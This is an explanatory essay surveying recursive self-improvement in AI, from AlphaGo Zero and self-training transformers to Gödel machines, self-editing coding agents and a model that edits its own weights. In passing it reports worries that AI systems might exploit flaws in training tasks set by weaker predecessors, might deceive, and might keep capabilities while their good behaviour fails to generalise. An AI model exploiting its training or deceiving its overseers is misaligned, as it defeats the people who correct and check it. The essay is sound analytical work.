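The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses these outputs to look ahead, running 1,600 simulations before each move, and usually finds a better move than the one the network rated most probable. After the program has played games against itself this way, gradient descent adjusts the weights so that the network's move probabilities come closer to the moves the search favored, and its estimates of the winner come closer to the actual results. In the next games the search starts from better probabilities, so it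 finds better moves, which become the next training examples.

Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in DeepMind's announcement of AlphaGo Zero that the program "becomes its own teacher". The phrase seems fair, because people supplied the correct answers for the one-weight network but only the rules of the game, the search procedure and the learning rule for AlphaGo Zero.

AlphaGo Zero started with random weights. After 36 hours of training, it played better than the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which DeepMind had trained over several months. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version by 100 games to 0.

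Silver and colleagues also trained a second network with the same architecture to predict the moves in a fixed collection of games by human experts. This network was stronger at first, but the self-taught one overtook it within 24 hours. So the system that produced its own training data did improve faster, but its advantage came from the data. Both were ordinary neural networks that learned by gradient descent, and neither could rewrite its learning rule.

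For a second run, DeepMind used a network with twice as many blocks of layers and trained it for 40 days, over 29 million games. It passed the Lee Sedol version within about three days and matched AlphaGo Master, a later version that had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, after about 21 days. The final ratings, on a scale where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, were 3,739 for the Lee Sedol version, 4,858 for Master and 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero. Very roughly, AlphaGo Zero gained 60 points a day between day 3 and day 21, and 17 a day after that.

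Progress slowed even though the program was learning from ever stronger games. It may have been approaching the best play possible in Go, or the most that a network of that size could learn, and we can't tell which from the curve. Either way, the feedback loop worked, with better players producing better training data, but improvement did not keep accelerating.

The player also owed much of its strength to its search, which people wrote. Training improved only the network that guided the search. Without the search, the fully trained network rated only 3,055, slightly below the first version of AlphaGo.

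### Networks that learn from their own answers

The rules of Go determine who won, so AlphaGo Zero always had a reliable check on its play. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) showed that a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can learn even from answers that nobody has checked. They taught it to add numbers written with the last digit first, so that it could carry digits as it wrote.

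The researchers first trained the transformer on 2 million correct addition examples of up to 16 digits. In each later round they had it answer 50,000 sums one digit longer than before, then trained it on those answers as if they were correct. It learned to add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, although the researchers never gave it correct answers for sums of more than 16 digits. This works because a network that has learned sums of one length can often get slightly longer ones right.

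The same method failed on addition written in the normal order. Wrong answers got into the training data and made the network worse, so it produced more wrong answers, and its performance collapsed within ten rounds. Most of the wrong answers were too short. When the researchers discarded any answer much shorter than the others in its batch, the network stayed above 98% accuracy up to 70 digits.

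For multiplication, the researchers trained five copies of the network and kept only the answers on which at least four agreed. On products of five-digit and six-digit numbers, this raised the average accuracy of the training data from 31% to 93.3%. With filtering, the difficulty the network could handle on some tasks grew exponentially from round to round.

So an ordinary transformer can show the acceleration that people associate with self-improving systems, at least for a while and on tasks like these. Humans still chose the filters and decided how quickly the problems should get harder.

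There is also direct evidence that a better model can produce better training data for itself. *FormulaSPIN* (2026) describes training a language model to write spreadsheet formulas using formulas it had written itself. Over successive rounds, the share of these formulas that exactly matched the correct one rose from 71.4% to 76.1%, and the share with syntax errors fell from 4.6% to 1.8%. The gains levelled off after three or four rounds, as the examples approached the best the model could produce.

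Most loops of this kind seem to level off early. In *ImProver 2* (2026), a model learned from its own earlier attempts to tidy up mathematical proofs. Most of the improvement came in the first two or three rounds, and later rounds either didn't help or made the model worse.

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed a similar loop for 15 rounds. One model wrote mathematics questions and another answered each of them several times, with the most common answer counting as correct. Accuracy peaked in round 4, held fairly steady, and began to fall in round 9. To find out why, Wang and colleagues trained a small model on each round's questions and answers, then measured how much worse it predicted those of the next round. By round 3 the difference had fallen to zero. Each round was adding almost nothing new, so the system was mostly practising what it could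 already do.

The decline can be far more severe. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) reports a run in which a model's success rate on programming problems rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 training steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. The first 50 steps alone would have looked like strong evidence that self-improvement is fast. This was a single run, so it shows only that such a collapse can happen.

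A reliable outside check helps a model improve itself. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a language model proposed its own tasks, and an interpreter, a program that runs code, supplied the correct answers. This roughly doubled the model's accuracy on a fresh exam. But gains did not reliably repeat in an earlier series from the same project, where the researchers applied one recipe to four separate copies of a model for three rounds each. Only one copy clearly improved in every round.

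Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found the same pattern more widely. Self-improvement is strongest where something like a proof checker can verify the results, and weakest where a model has only its own judgment to rely on. Another survey, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), describes evidence that just retraining a realistic language model on its own text doesn't improve it, and that the reported gains depend on prompts and filters that people designed. The network is therefore only partly improving itself, because it produces the examples but people design the process that selects the good ones.

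### Self-improving, but not recursive?

Many people would accept all of this but object that an ordinary network's learning rule never changes, so the network improves itself but not recursively.

Eliezer Yudkowsky draws the line in a similar place. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, he wrote that the rapid progress in Go showed "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM" (a nickname for an explosive takeoff). In about two years, Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to being far beyond them, which he attributed to people improving and simplifying the design. He was evidently using "self-improvement" in a narrower sense than the broad one, which clearly covers AlphaGo Zero. But his narrower sense creates a different difficulty for the intuition, because if a system can gain ability that quickly without self-improvement, rapid gains are no sign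 that a system is improving itself.

Whether AlphaGo Zero is recursive depends on what counts as the process of improvement. If the process includes the network's weights, the program is recursive, because each new set of weights guides the search that produces the next training examples and so affects the next improvement. If the process is only the search code, the objective and the learning rule, then it never changes, and the program is not recursive. It seems most accurate to say that AlphaGo Zero improves its training data recursively, using a fixed method.

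The fixed method is a limitation, because AlphaGo Zero could not enlarge its steps or replace its search with a better one. When DeepMind wanted a larger network for the 40-day run, its researchers had to build one and restart training from random play. A system able to redesign itself might have made that change and kept what it had already learned.

Chen and colleagues instead distinguish *bounded self-refinement* from *open-ended* recursive self-improvement. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed outside standard. In the open-ended kind, the system also changes the standard or the method of improvement, with nothing fixed outside it. They found that nearly all of the research concerns the bounded kind.

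AlphaGo Zero is bounded, because the rules of Go always determine who won. But the self-editing program from the opening example could easily be bounded too, if it keeps whichever edits score higher on a test that people wrote.

Anyone who raises this objection therefore gives up the uniqueness assumption as people usually state it. Ordinary networks do improve themselves, some of them speed up their own learning, and some produce better training data as they get better. The remaining claim is that a learning rule which people chose and the network cannot rewrite will limit the network's improvement. That may be true, but it needs its own evidence, especially since training can produce an inner learner, a learning procedure inside the network that works without changing the weights.

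## Is a fixed learning rule a real handicap?

A fixed learning rule can slow a network down. The one-weight network learns much faster with a step size of 0.05 than with 0.01, so a network that could change its own step size would seem to have an advantage.

But it would need some way to choose the new step size. Suppose it doubles the step size after every step that lowers the error and halves it after every step that raises it. After four steps, its weight is 0.065 from the target, compared with 0.45 for the network whose step size stays at 0.01. The next step size, 0.16, is too large, so the fifth step overshoots and the error rises. After that, the error alternately falls and rises, and from the 23rd step onwards the network with the fixed step size is closer to the target.

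The self-adjusting network also has a fixed rule: double after success, halve after failure. It could replace that rule with a better one only if it had some way to choose the replacement. Something still has to determine which rewrites to keep, however many levels the network can rewrite.

### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine is probably the most thorough attempt to design a learner with no fixed method. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer that starts with a problem solver, which can be any conventional learning algorithm, and a proof searcher, which looks for changes worth making. The machine can overwrite both programs. It also starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its code, what is known about its environment, and a utility function, such as the expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime.

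Before the machine changes any of its code, the searcher must prove that making the change now gives a higher expected utility than leaving the code alone and searching further. This comparison includes the chance of finding a better change later, so the machine doesn't always take the first improvement it finds. Expected utility also includes a change's effects on all later changes, so the machine needs no separate rule for improving its rule. Schmidhuber describes this as collapsing all the levels of learning to learn into one. Yudkowsky later wrote about levels of mind in much the same way.

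The machine could still change a great deal. It could give the problem solver more processor time, reorder the proof search, or add new axioms that follow from the old ones. It could adopt a different utility function if the switch counted as an improvement under the old one. If its lifetime were known to be 100 years, it might spend ten of them building faster hardware. If repeating one simple action forever earned the highest reward, it might delete its proof searcher.

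Even so, the machine cannot change the parts of memory reserved for the hardware, such as the clock. Its original axioms and utility function also continue to influence it, because they determine which first rewrite it accepts. And it must ignore any rewrite it cannot prove useful. Kurt Gödel showed that every consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so there can be helpful rewrites that the machine will never make. With limited time and memory, it must also pass up rewrites whose proofs are too long to find.

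The search for a proof could take an extremely long time. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries programs that write proofs, and gives longer programs a smaller share of its time. If there are ten kinds of instruction, a program of 20 instructions gets 1/10²⁰ of the time. If that program needs one second to write its proof, the searcher could take around three trillion years to find the proof. A better searcher might be much faster, but the machine has to find its first rewrite with the initial one.

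Until then, all of the Gödel machine's performance comes from its original problem solver. If that solver were an ordinary neural network, the machine would start out as the same network with less processor time, since the proof search uses some of it. Schmidhuber proves that each change the machine makes is the best it can justify, but not that it improves quickly or makes any changes at all.

People who build self-modifying systems have therefore mostly given up on proofs. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) says that practical successors of the Gödel machine use statistical estimates or test scores to decide which changes to keep. People usually supply these tests, so people have fixed what counts as an improvement even when the system can rewrite its own code.

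### Learning with frozen weights

A fixed learning rule can also produce a network that learns in a second way, from examples in its input. Suppose each training example now consists of a few pairs of numbers that share a hidden multiplier, followed by a new input. The correct output for 5 is 20 after the pairs (1, 4) and (2, 8), but 35 after (1, 7) and (2, 14). No single multiplier is right for both, so gradient descent can make the error small only by finding weights that let the network work out the multiplier from the pairs it is given.

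After training, people can freeze the weights and show the network pairs with a multiplier that wasn't in the training data. If training went well, the network will still give roughly the right answer. It now contains an inner learner, a learning procedure that nobody wrote. Gradient descent produced this procedure because it improved performance on the training tasks.

Language models have a similar ability, called *in-context learning*. When a user puts a few worked examples in the prompt, the model applies the pattern to a new case. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Brown and colleagues (2020) with the most prominent early demonstration that large models can learn many kinds of task this way.

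*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how this works. In a transformer, an attention layer gathers information from the prompt and passes it to a layer of ordinary weights. Suppose that without examples in the prompt, attention passes on 3 and the next weight is 2, so the result is 6. With examples, attention passes on 4.5, so the result is 9. Without the examples, the weight would have to be 3 to give 9, so adding them has the same effect as raising the weight from 2 to 3.

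The same holds for whole layers. If a is the output of attention without the examples, δ is the change they cause, and W is the table of weights in the next layer, then the smallest equivalent change to the weights is

ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

With single numbers this is Wδ/a, or 2 × 1.5 / 3 = 1. The network never calculates this change, and its stored weights stay the same. The equivalent change also differs for each input and disappears when the examples are removed.

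In one simplified case, the effect is exactly a step of gradient descent. Dherin and colleagues chose the weights of a small transformer by hand so that, when given examples, it responds as if it had first been trained on them. Suppose its implied multiplier starts at 1, its inner step size is 0.02, and the error is half the squared difference. After being given the pair (3, 6), it behaves as if the multiplier were 1.18, so it outputs 11.8 for an input of 10. The one-weight network also reached 1.18 after its first training step.

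The inner step size in this example is stored in the transformer's weights, so ordinary training could change it. A fixed outer rule may therefore still train a network to have a better inner rule for learning from examples. This is a serious problem for the idea that only a self-editing system can change how it learns.

It is uncertain how far real language models work like this. The hand-chosen weights show that a transformer can carry out gradient descent internally, but not that training will lead it to do so. Dherin and colleagues describe the mechanisms of in-context learning as "still largely unknown". They also point out that any series of weight changes can be written as gradient steps on a suitably chosen error, so the general version of their result is weaker than it may sound. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025)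 extends the mathematics to more realistic transformers, but tests it only on simple regression tasks.

Another account treats in-context learning as a kind of Bayesian inference, in which the model infers which of the concepts it learned in training best fits the examples. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a different line of research, in which researchers condense a few examples into a single list of numbers called a *function vector*. When they add this vector to the model's internal state, the model may perform the task without seeing the examples.

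These accounts may all be partly right, but they suggest different limits. If examples mainly select a skill the model already has, the inner learner cannot take the model far beyond its training. The model might go further if it learns something new from the examples. In either case, the model normally loses what it has learned when the prompt is gone.

### The argument from evolution

Human history seems to show that an inner learner can far outpace the process that made it. Evolution took millions of years to shape the human brain, and people with roughly the same brains then developed science and industry in a few thousand. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, used this comparison in 2022 to predict a "sharp left turn". At some point, Soares expects, an AI's abilities will extend far beyond the situations it trained on, to fields such as physics and bioengineering. People didn't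 need generations of natural selection among rocket engineers before they could reach the Moon, and an AI might not need specific training for its greatest feats either. (Soares's main worry is that the AI's good behaviour will not extend in the same way.)

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) replies to a version of this argument in which gradient descent creates something inside the network that gains abilities much faster than gradient descent can add them. Pope accepts that evolution produced such a learner, but thinks the reason it did doesn't apply to AI.

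If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution adjusts the genes only once. By Pope's account, other animals lose all of this learning when they die. Humans pass some of it on through culture. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture passes on over 100,000 updates for each one that evolution makes.

This calculation treats a brain update as worth at least as much as a generation of natural selection, an assumption Pope thinks is probably too cautious. The figures are rough guesses, but even if the result were a thousand times too high, culture would still be about a hundred times faster than evolution.

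On this view, human progress took off because people stopped losing nearly everything they learned, which required no sudden improvement in the brain. AI developers don't waste learning on that scale. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, instead of training millions of small ones and deleting them. They do train each new model from scratch, but with far more computing power than the last. If each model used ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11% as much as the newest, so carrying over all their training would save very little computing power.

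Pope also mentions a training method designed to produce fast inner learning, which spent 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner process as on the outer one. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner computation and got about the same performance. To repeat the human case, developers would have to give the inner process billions of times more computation than the outer one.

The reply is convincing about the size of the jump, but one part of it fits language models less well. A model may learn a good deal within a conversation and lose it all at the end, much as the animals in Pope's argument lose what they have learned when they die. Keeping the useful parts could work a little like culture. But it would not bring a billionfold gain unless conversations contained vastly more learning than training does, and there is no good evidence that they do.

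Pope doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. AI systems might speed up AI research, with progress accelerating sharply around the time they contribute more than people do, or they might collect new training data much faster than human scientists could. Pope expects either process to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, since neither would suddenly introduce a learner many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it.

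The human example is a poor argument that rewriting one's own learning rule is important. Soares remarks in a note that people don't understand or control their minds well enough to improve themselves recursively, yet they easily outstrip other animals. Human history is, if anything, evidence that a learner can go a very long way with a learning rule it cannot rewrite.

### Two objections to Pope

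A reader replied to Pope that this wasn't the argument Soares had made. Soares's essay mentions neither gradient descent nor an inner learner. It concerns what happens when an AI becomes generally capable, by whatever method. The reader argued that human-level ability matters because an AI at that level can reflect, deceive and have ideas no person has had. Pope answered that Soares clearly had present training methods in mind, and that the essay already covered gains from sources other than gradient descent.

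The reader seems right about what Soares wrote. Soares explains in a note that the sharp left turn is not about recursive self-improvement, which is only one way it could happen. So Pope's arithmetic doesn't refute Soares's prediction. It does weaken the claim that an inner learner will outpace gradient descent because human culture outpaced evolution, which is the claim that matters for comparing learning systems. Soares had already met a similar reply, that the invention of culture might explain human success, and chose not to argue the point.

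Steven Byrnes raises a different objection in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor model for AI training, but thinks Pope explains only part of human progress. Progress requires people to produce and share ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. Pope discusses how people produce and share ideas at length, but largely leaves out how they select and build on them.

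Byrnes imagines locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper. They would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data or anyone marking their work, because they can judge which ideas make sense and their judgment improves with practice. In early 2025, Byrnes argued that publicly available models could not do this to any significant degree. A model might notice an error during a conversation, but it could not remove the error from its permanent knowledge, as a person can. Byrnes expected some later system to acquire all of these abilities and go far beyond existing human knowledge, probably through a transition more gradual than a single training run.

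Byrnes quotes Pope's view that a system can learn without outside help in any field where it is better at judging answers than at producing them. It can produce many answers and train on the ones it rates highest. Byrnes accepts this as part of the explanation but adds that judgment can also improve, even without outside confirmation of what is true. Mathematicians improved their judgment this way for centuries before computer programs could check their proofs.

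The experiments on models that train on their own answers fit Pope's emphasis on judgment fairly well. But most ran for only a few rounds, so they are weak evidence about what a more capable system could do over months.

Byrnes's mathematicians don't rewrite their brains either. If Byrnes is right, the lack of a good way to judge new ideas and store the results holds today's networks back more than their fixed learning rule does. Byrnes prefers to compare gradient descent to learning within a human lifetime, and evolution to engineers searching for a better training setup. In that analogy, ordinary training is already the fast process, so no faster learner has to emerge inside it.

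### Editing oneself and understanding oneself

Lermen's case for direct self-modification assumes that an AI understands its own network and can edit it. He imagines a model that realises its working memory is too small for research and enlarges it directly. An AI that treats its own network as a black box might notice the same shortage without knowing how to fix it. It would have to select better data, tune settings and improve training tasks, then see whether scores go up, as human researchers do. Lermen expects this slower process to be more likely to go wrong too, because a new generation of AIs might learn to exploit flaws in training tasks designed by a weaker one.

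A reply to Lermen's post calls direct self-modification *introspective* self-improvement and automated AI research *extrospective* self-improvement. Its author expects the boundary to blur, since an AI trained to study the insides of neural networks could study its own.

These distinctions combine self-editing with understanding, but an AI can do either without the other. The network that doubles its step size until it overshoots is editing itself without understanding what it is doing. An AI can also understand a network that it isn't running on. If it studies an exact copy of itself, it can learn the same things about the weights and test a change more safely. Lermen's example therefore seems to depend mostly on the AI's insight, and much less on whether it edits itself or a copy.

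A November 2026 experiment shows how the boundary can become unclear. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), Fan and colleagues had a language model diagnose its own failures and edit its weights. Faisal's *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (2026) describes the main test. The researchers gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its graded answers to mathematics problems, and the ability to run itself. The model found a pattern in its internal activity that separated the answers it finished from those that ran out of space, and changed its weights to weaken that pattern. Its accuracy rose by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems it had not seen. A second, independent editing session also produced a significant improvement.

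*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* also tests whether the model can repair a damaged copy of itself. In a comment on the paper, Downes (2026) notes that self-repair worked better in larger models.

Lermen had written that current AI systems have no special insight into their own opaque workings. Fan and colleagues' result shows that a model can find out something useful about its own weights and act on it. But it did so by measuring itself, and an outside researcher with the same tools could presumably have found the same pattern. The edit was direct self-modification, but it changed how the model answers questions, not how it finds edits, so it is not yet the kind of loop Lermen has in mind.

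Another reader asked Lermen why anyone should expect direct editing to matter much. At the time, progress came mainly from more computing power, human research and experiments, while efforts to understand and edit networks directly had done little to improve their abilities. Lermen thinks direct self-modification will probably come eventually, perhaps after automated researchers discover designs that are easier to understand. In that case, the slower process, starting with ordinary neural networks, would lead to the faster one.

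### Is there an introspection threshold?

Zhang and colleagues propose that lasting self-improvement requires insight of this kind. They start from an observation by the mathematician John von Neumann about machines that build other machines. Machines below a certain level of complexity can only build simpler ones, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves. Von Neumann's self-copying machine needed a description of itself, and Zhang and colleagues argue that a self-improving AI similarly needs a model of how it works.

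They list four abilities the system must have: it must build a model of its own processing, run that model to predict its behaviour, compare the predictions with what it actually does, and change itself to fix the discrepancies. They find only "quasi-introspection" in current language models. Models can often estimate whether they know an answer, for example. But studies disagree about whether a model knows anything about itself that other models don't. In one, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on that behaviour could. In another, models predicted their own judgments of grammar no better than similar models predicted those same judgments.

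Another difficulty is that a model's weights take up far more space than its prompt can hold, so it cannot simply read them all. Tools like those in Fan and colleagues' experiment partly get around this by letting the model measure parts of its network without reading all of it.

The mathematics supports a narrower claim than the idea of a threshold suggests. Zhang and colleagues prove that, within their formal model, a self-contained program can deliberately change every part of itself only if it has a full description of itself. They acknowledge that they haven't proved such a program will keep improving. The program also still has to test its changes, because Rice's theorem implies that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary change to a program is an improvement. Their program therefore evaluates changes by simulating them for a limited number of steps.

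An AI also doesn't seem to need a complete model of itself to do AI research. Human scientists have improved their methods for centuries, though they can't simulate their own brains, and AI researchers build better networks without understanding most of what the weights do. An AI that builds a successor needs to know what to try and how to test it. The threshold, if it exists, seems to apply more to complete and independent self-modification than to rapid progress.

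### The differences that remain

An ordinary network's learning rule is fixed only for one training run. Its developers can choose another rule for the next network, and AI systems can do the same if they take over the developers' work. The table compares ordinary training and inner learning with the two kinds of AI-driven improvement that Lermen distinguishes.

| | Ordinary training | Inner learner | Direct self-modification | Automated AI research |
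|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which parts can change | The weights | Internal activity, while the examples are in the prompt | In principle almost any software, including the learning rule; in Fan and colleagues' test, some weights | Any part of a successor, including its learning rule |
| Time and cost per round | Low for one step; days to months for a large run | About as much as producing an answer | Potentially low, since an edit needs no new training run | High if each round requires large experiments or a new training run |
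| Insight into its own workings | None needed | None needed | Essential for planned changes; partial at best today | Helpful, but skill at research can be enough |
| How an improvement is checked | Error on examples, then a test on new ones | Usually no separate check | A proof in the Gödel machine; in practice, test scores before and after | Experiments and tests on the successor |

The clearest advantage of direct self-modification is that each round of improvement could be short, but this depends on how long it takes to check a change. Suppose an AI edits its own weights in an hour and then needs three weeks of tests to see whether the edit helped. Making the edit in one minute would shorten the round by only about 0.2%. Direct self-modification can be much faster where a quick test is reliable, as in the game of Go, but ordinary networks have also improved themselves fastest under those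 conditions.

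## Have self-modifying systems beaten ordinary training in experiments?

Early attempts to build a program that improves itself tended to start well and then stall. The best known is Lenat's Eurisko, which could revise its own rules of thumb. Hall (2007) writes in *Self-improving AI* that Eurisko and Lenat's earlier program AM came closest to the kind of learning AI researchers had hoped for, but both stopped making progress. Programs that learned from experience generally couldn't learn outside a predefined area, and the more general ones "learned" only when somebody programmed them.

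After decades of this, some researchers concluded that no machine could go on improving itself without limit, and they called the belief that one could the *bootstrap fallacy*. Hall agreed that many machines had a low limit, but doubted that all possible machines must have one. Evolution also searches, builds a structure and then has a larger space to search, so by the same reasoning it should have stalled at single-celled life.

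Yampolskiy's optimising compiler stalls for a simpler reason. Running it on its own code makes it faster but doesn't add any new optimisations, so once it has applied all the ones it has, it can't improve itself further.

### When is a gain recursive?

The compiler gets better at its job without getting better at finding improvements. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) proposes a test to distinguish these two kinds of progress. Under this test, a gain is recursive if a system helps build a successor that needs less work to improve by a similar amount again, or that can improve more with the same work. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue over several generations.

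Suppose an agent uses 100 hours of computing to raise its score by five points. If its successor can make a comparable improvement in 80 hours, the gain was recursive. If the successor needs 120 hours, the agent has improved, but improvements are getting harder to find. With twice as many computers, the successor could still finish sooner, in 60 hours, so the test counts total computing work rather than calendar time. For a similar reason, Yampolskiy's *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software* (2015) doesn't count buying more memory as recursive improvement.

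A convincing experiment also needs a control. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes evidence that a system can change its improver, the part that makes the improvements, from controlled results, which compare matched learners given equal resources. To judge each experiment, we therefore need to know what the system changed, what it couldn't change, whether its gains grew, and what ordinary training would have achieved with the same computing power.

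### Networks that change how they learn

In 2021, researchers at Google used neural networks as the learning rule. A *learned optimizer* is a network that computes how another network's weights should change. In the one-weight example, a person chose to multiply the slope by 0.01 and subtract the result. A learned optimizer would instead take the slope as input and compute the change.

A learned optimizer has its own weights, which researchers normally train with a hand-designed rule such as Adam, a popular form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, used other learned optimizers instead. They gave ten optimizers random weights and had them train one another. About every three hours, they compared two of the ten on 100 learning tasks and kept the better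 one, together with the optimizer that was training it.

At first the optimizers learned slowly or failed completely. After several days they matched Adam when it used a single step size for every task. Progress then sped up because better optimizers were doing the training, and eventually they beat Adam even when the researchers tuned its step size separately for each task.

This is a real feedback loop in the learning rule, and its gains grew for a while. But it began with random optimizers that could hardly train anything, so it had plenty of room to speed up. As with the two-layer network, acceleration from such a low start doesn't mean the whole process was fast.

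The run used 500,000 processor cores for ten days. Metz and colleagues didn't report a comparison run in which Adam trained the optimizers for the same ten days, so we can't tell whether self-training was faster. The optimizers couldn't change their own architecture, the tasks, or the contest that selected the winners.

The final comparison with Adam is less impressive than it sounds because it used the same range of tasks as the training, and learned optimizers had a poor record on unfamiliar problems. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020), an earlier project that used a finished learned optimizer to train new ones from scratch, described previous learned optimizers as brittle and ineffective across diverse problems.

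SEAL, a system from MIT, changes less, keeping gradient descent but letting a language model write its own training material (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025, *Self-Adapting Language Models*). The model reads a passage and lists some of its implications. Gradient descent then trains the model on the passage and the list, and the researchers test it with questions about the passage without showing it the text again. They then train the model to write more lists like the ones that led to better answers.

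The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly. GPT-4.1 is a much larger model from OpenAI.

| What the model trained on | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and its own list, before practice | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and a list by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and its own list, after practice | 47.0 | 43.8 |

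Practice at writing lists added 7.3 points for single passages and 2.8 points for 200 passages together. This is arguably a recursive gain by Sunehag's test, since the model learns more from a new passage after practice than before. But the lists became more detailed, and simply asking for longer lists also helped, so some of the gain may come from training on more text.

After two rounds of practice, the model's lists were better than GPT-4.1's, but further rounds added less and less. Testing each list took 30 to 45 seconds because the model had to train on it first, so testing the two rounds' 500 lists one at a time would take about four to six hours. The model also gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones.

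In a second experiment, on visual puzzles, the model chose how to vary its training examples and set the step size. Practice raised its success rate from 20% to 72.5%. A procedure designed by people solved every puzzle, but the researchers had chosen the puzzles because a good procedure of this kind could solve them. The model could choose settings for gradient descent but not replace it. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, notes that a model could in principle write arbitrary code to change itself, but the paper keeps a similar restriction because there are too many possible changes to search.

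### Programs that rewrite their own code

An AI agent consists of a language model and the ordinary code around it, called the *harness*. The harness controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and what happens to its answers. An agent that writes software can edit its own harness, much like the self-editing program in the opening example.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a self-modifying agent that had just two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive. The system relies on test scores instead of the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needed before it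 changed anything.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a collection of programming tasks, up from 20%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The features the agent added to itself were sensible but fairly ordinary. For example, it added a way to replace part of a file without rewriting the rest, and it began making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best.

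The SWE-bench gain averages slightly under 0.4 percentage points a round. Letting the improved agents do the editing did help, which is evidence for a feedback loop. In a control where the original agent made every change, gains came early and then tapered off quickly, while the self-modifying version kept improving.

The language model and the rules for choosing agents from the archive stayed fixed. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The best agent roughly matched the leading human-designed open-source agent but performed worse than the best closed systems of the time.

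The experiment also allows a rough comparison between self-editing and switching to a newer model. When the researchers replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the self-edited agent solved 59.5%. The newer model alone did not improve the original agent's score, so self-editing helped more in this one comparison. However, the original agent had only two basic tools and may have been too crude to show what the newer model could do.

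Better code can also speed up the training of the weights. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses Gemini language models to evolve programs, found a faster way to do one of the calculations involved in training Gemini. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that this made the calculation 23% faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. Gemini therefore helped speed up its own training, but only slightly. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that such systems can make training more efficient, but the research process that finds the savings doesn't become more efficient.

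### Do better agents make better improvers?

Since the Darwin Gödel Machine, researchers have tried more directly to improve agents' ability to improve themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several successors, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by how well all its descendants perform. This is closer to Sunehag's test, because an agent with a mediocre score of its own might still be good at producing better agents.

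In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a human-written step turns an agent's test results into instructions for the next change, and no agent can alter that step. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) goes further by making the step part of the program that the agent edits. This brought no clear advantage on Polyglot, where the new system's score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

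Outside coding, the new system needed less human help. *Hyperagents* reached 71% accuracy at predicting whether AI conferences had accepted particular papers. The Darwin Gödel Machine stayed at zero unless people rewrote its instructions for the task, which raised its accuracy to 59%. The difference between 71% and 59% was not statistically significant. The starting agent failed because it gave its answers in the wrong format, not because its language model lacked knowledge about papers, so the zeros make the progress look larger than it was.

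The most informative experiment measured the improver separately from the agents it produced. It froze improvers that had developed while working on paper review and robot training, then gave each one 50 attempts to produce a program that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, a task it had never worked on. The best programs typically reached 63% accuracy, while the original improver typically made no progress in the same number of attempts. Transferring only the improver gave 62%, compared with 10% for transferring only the program it had been improving.

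This is a controlled result, and it passes Sunehag's test if each attempt counts as the same amount of work. Earlier self-modification had produced an improver that could achieve far more in 50 attempts. It had added features such as a log of each version's score and a memory of which changes had worked. Part of its advantage again came from getting past the wrong format, so the contrast between 63% and zero overstates how much better it was at improving a program that already worked.

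The advantage also shrank in longer runs. After 200 rounds in which the improvers were free to keep changing, the runs that began with transferred agents reached 64% and those that began from scratch reached 61%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues state that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

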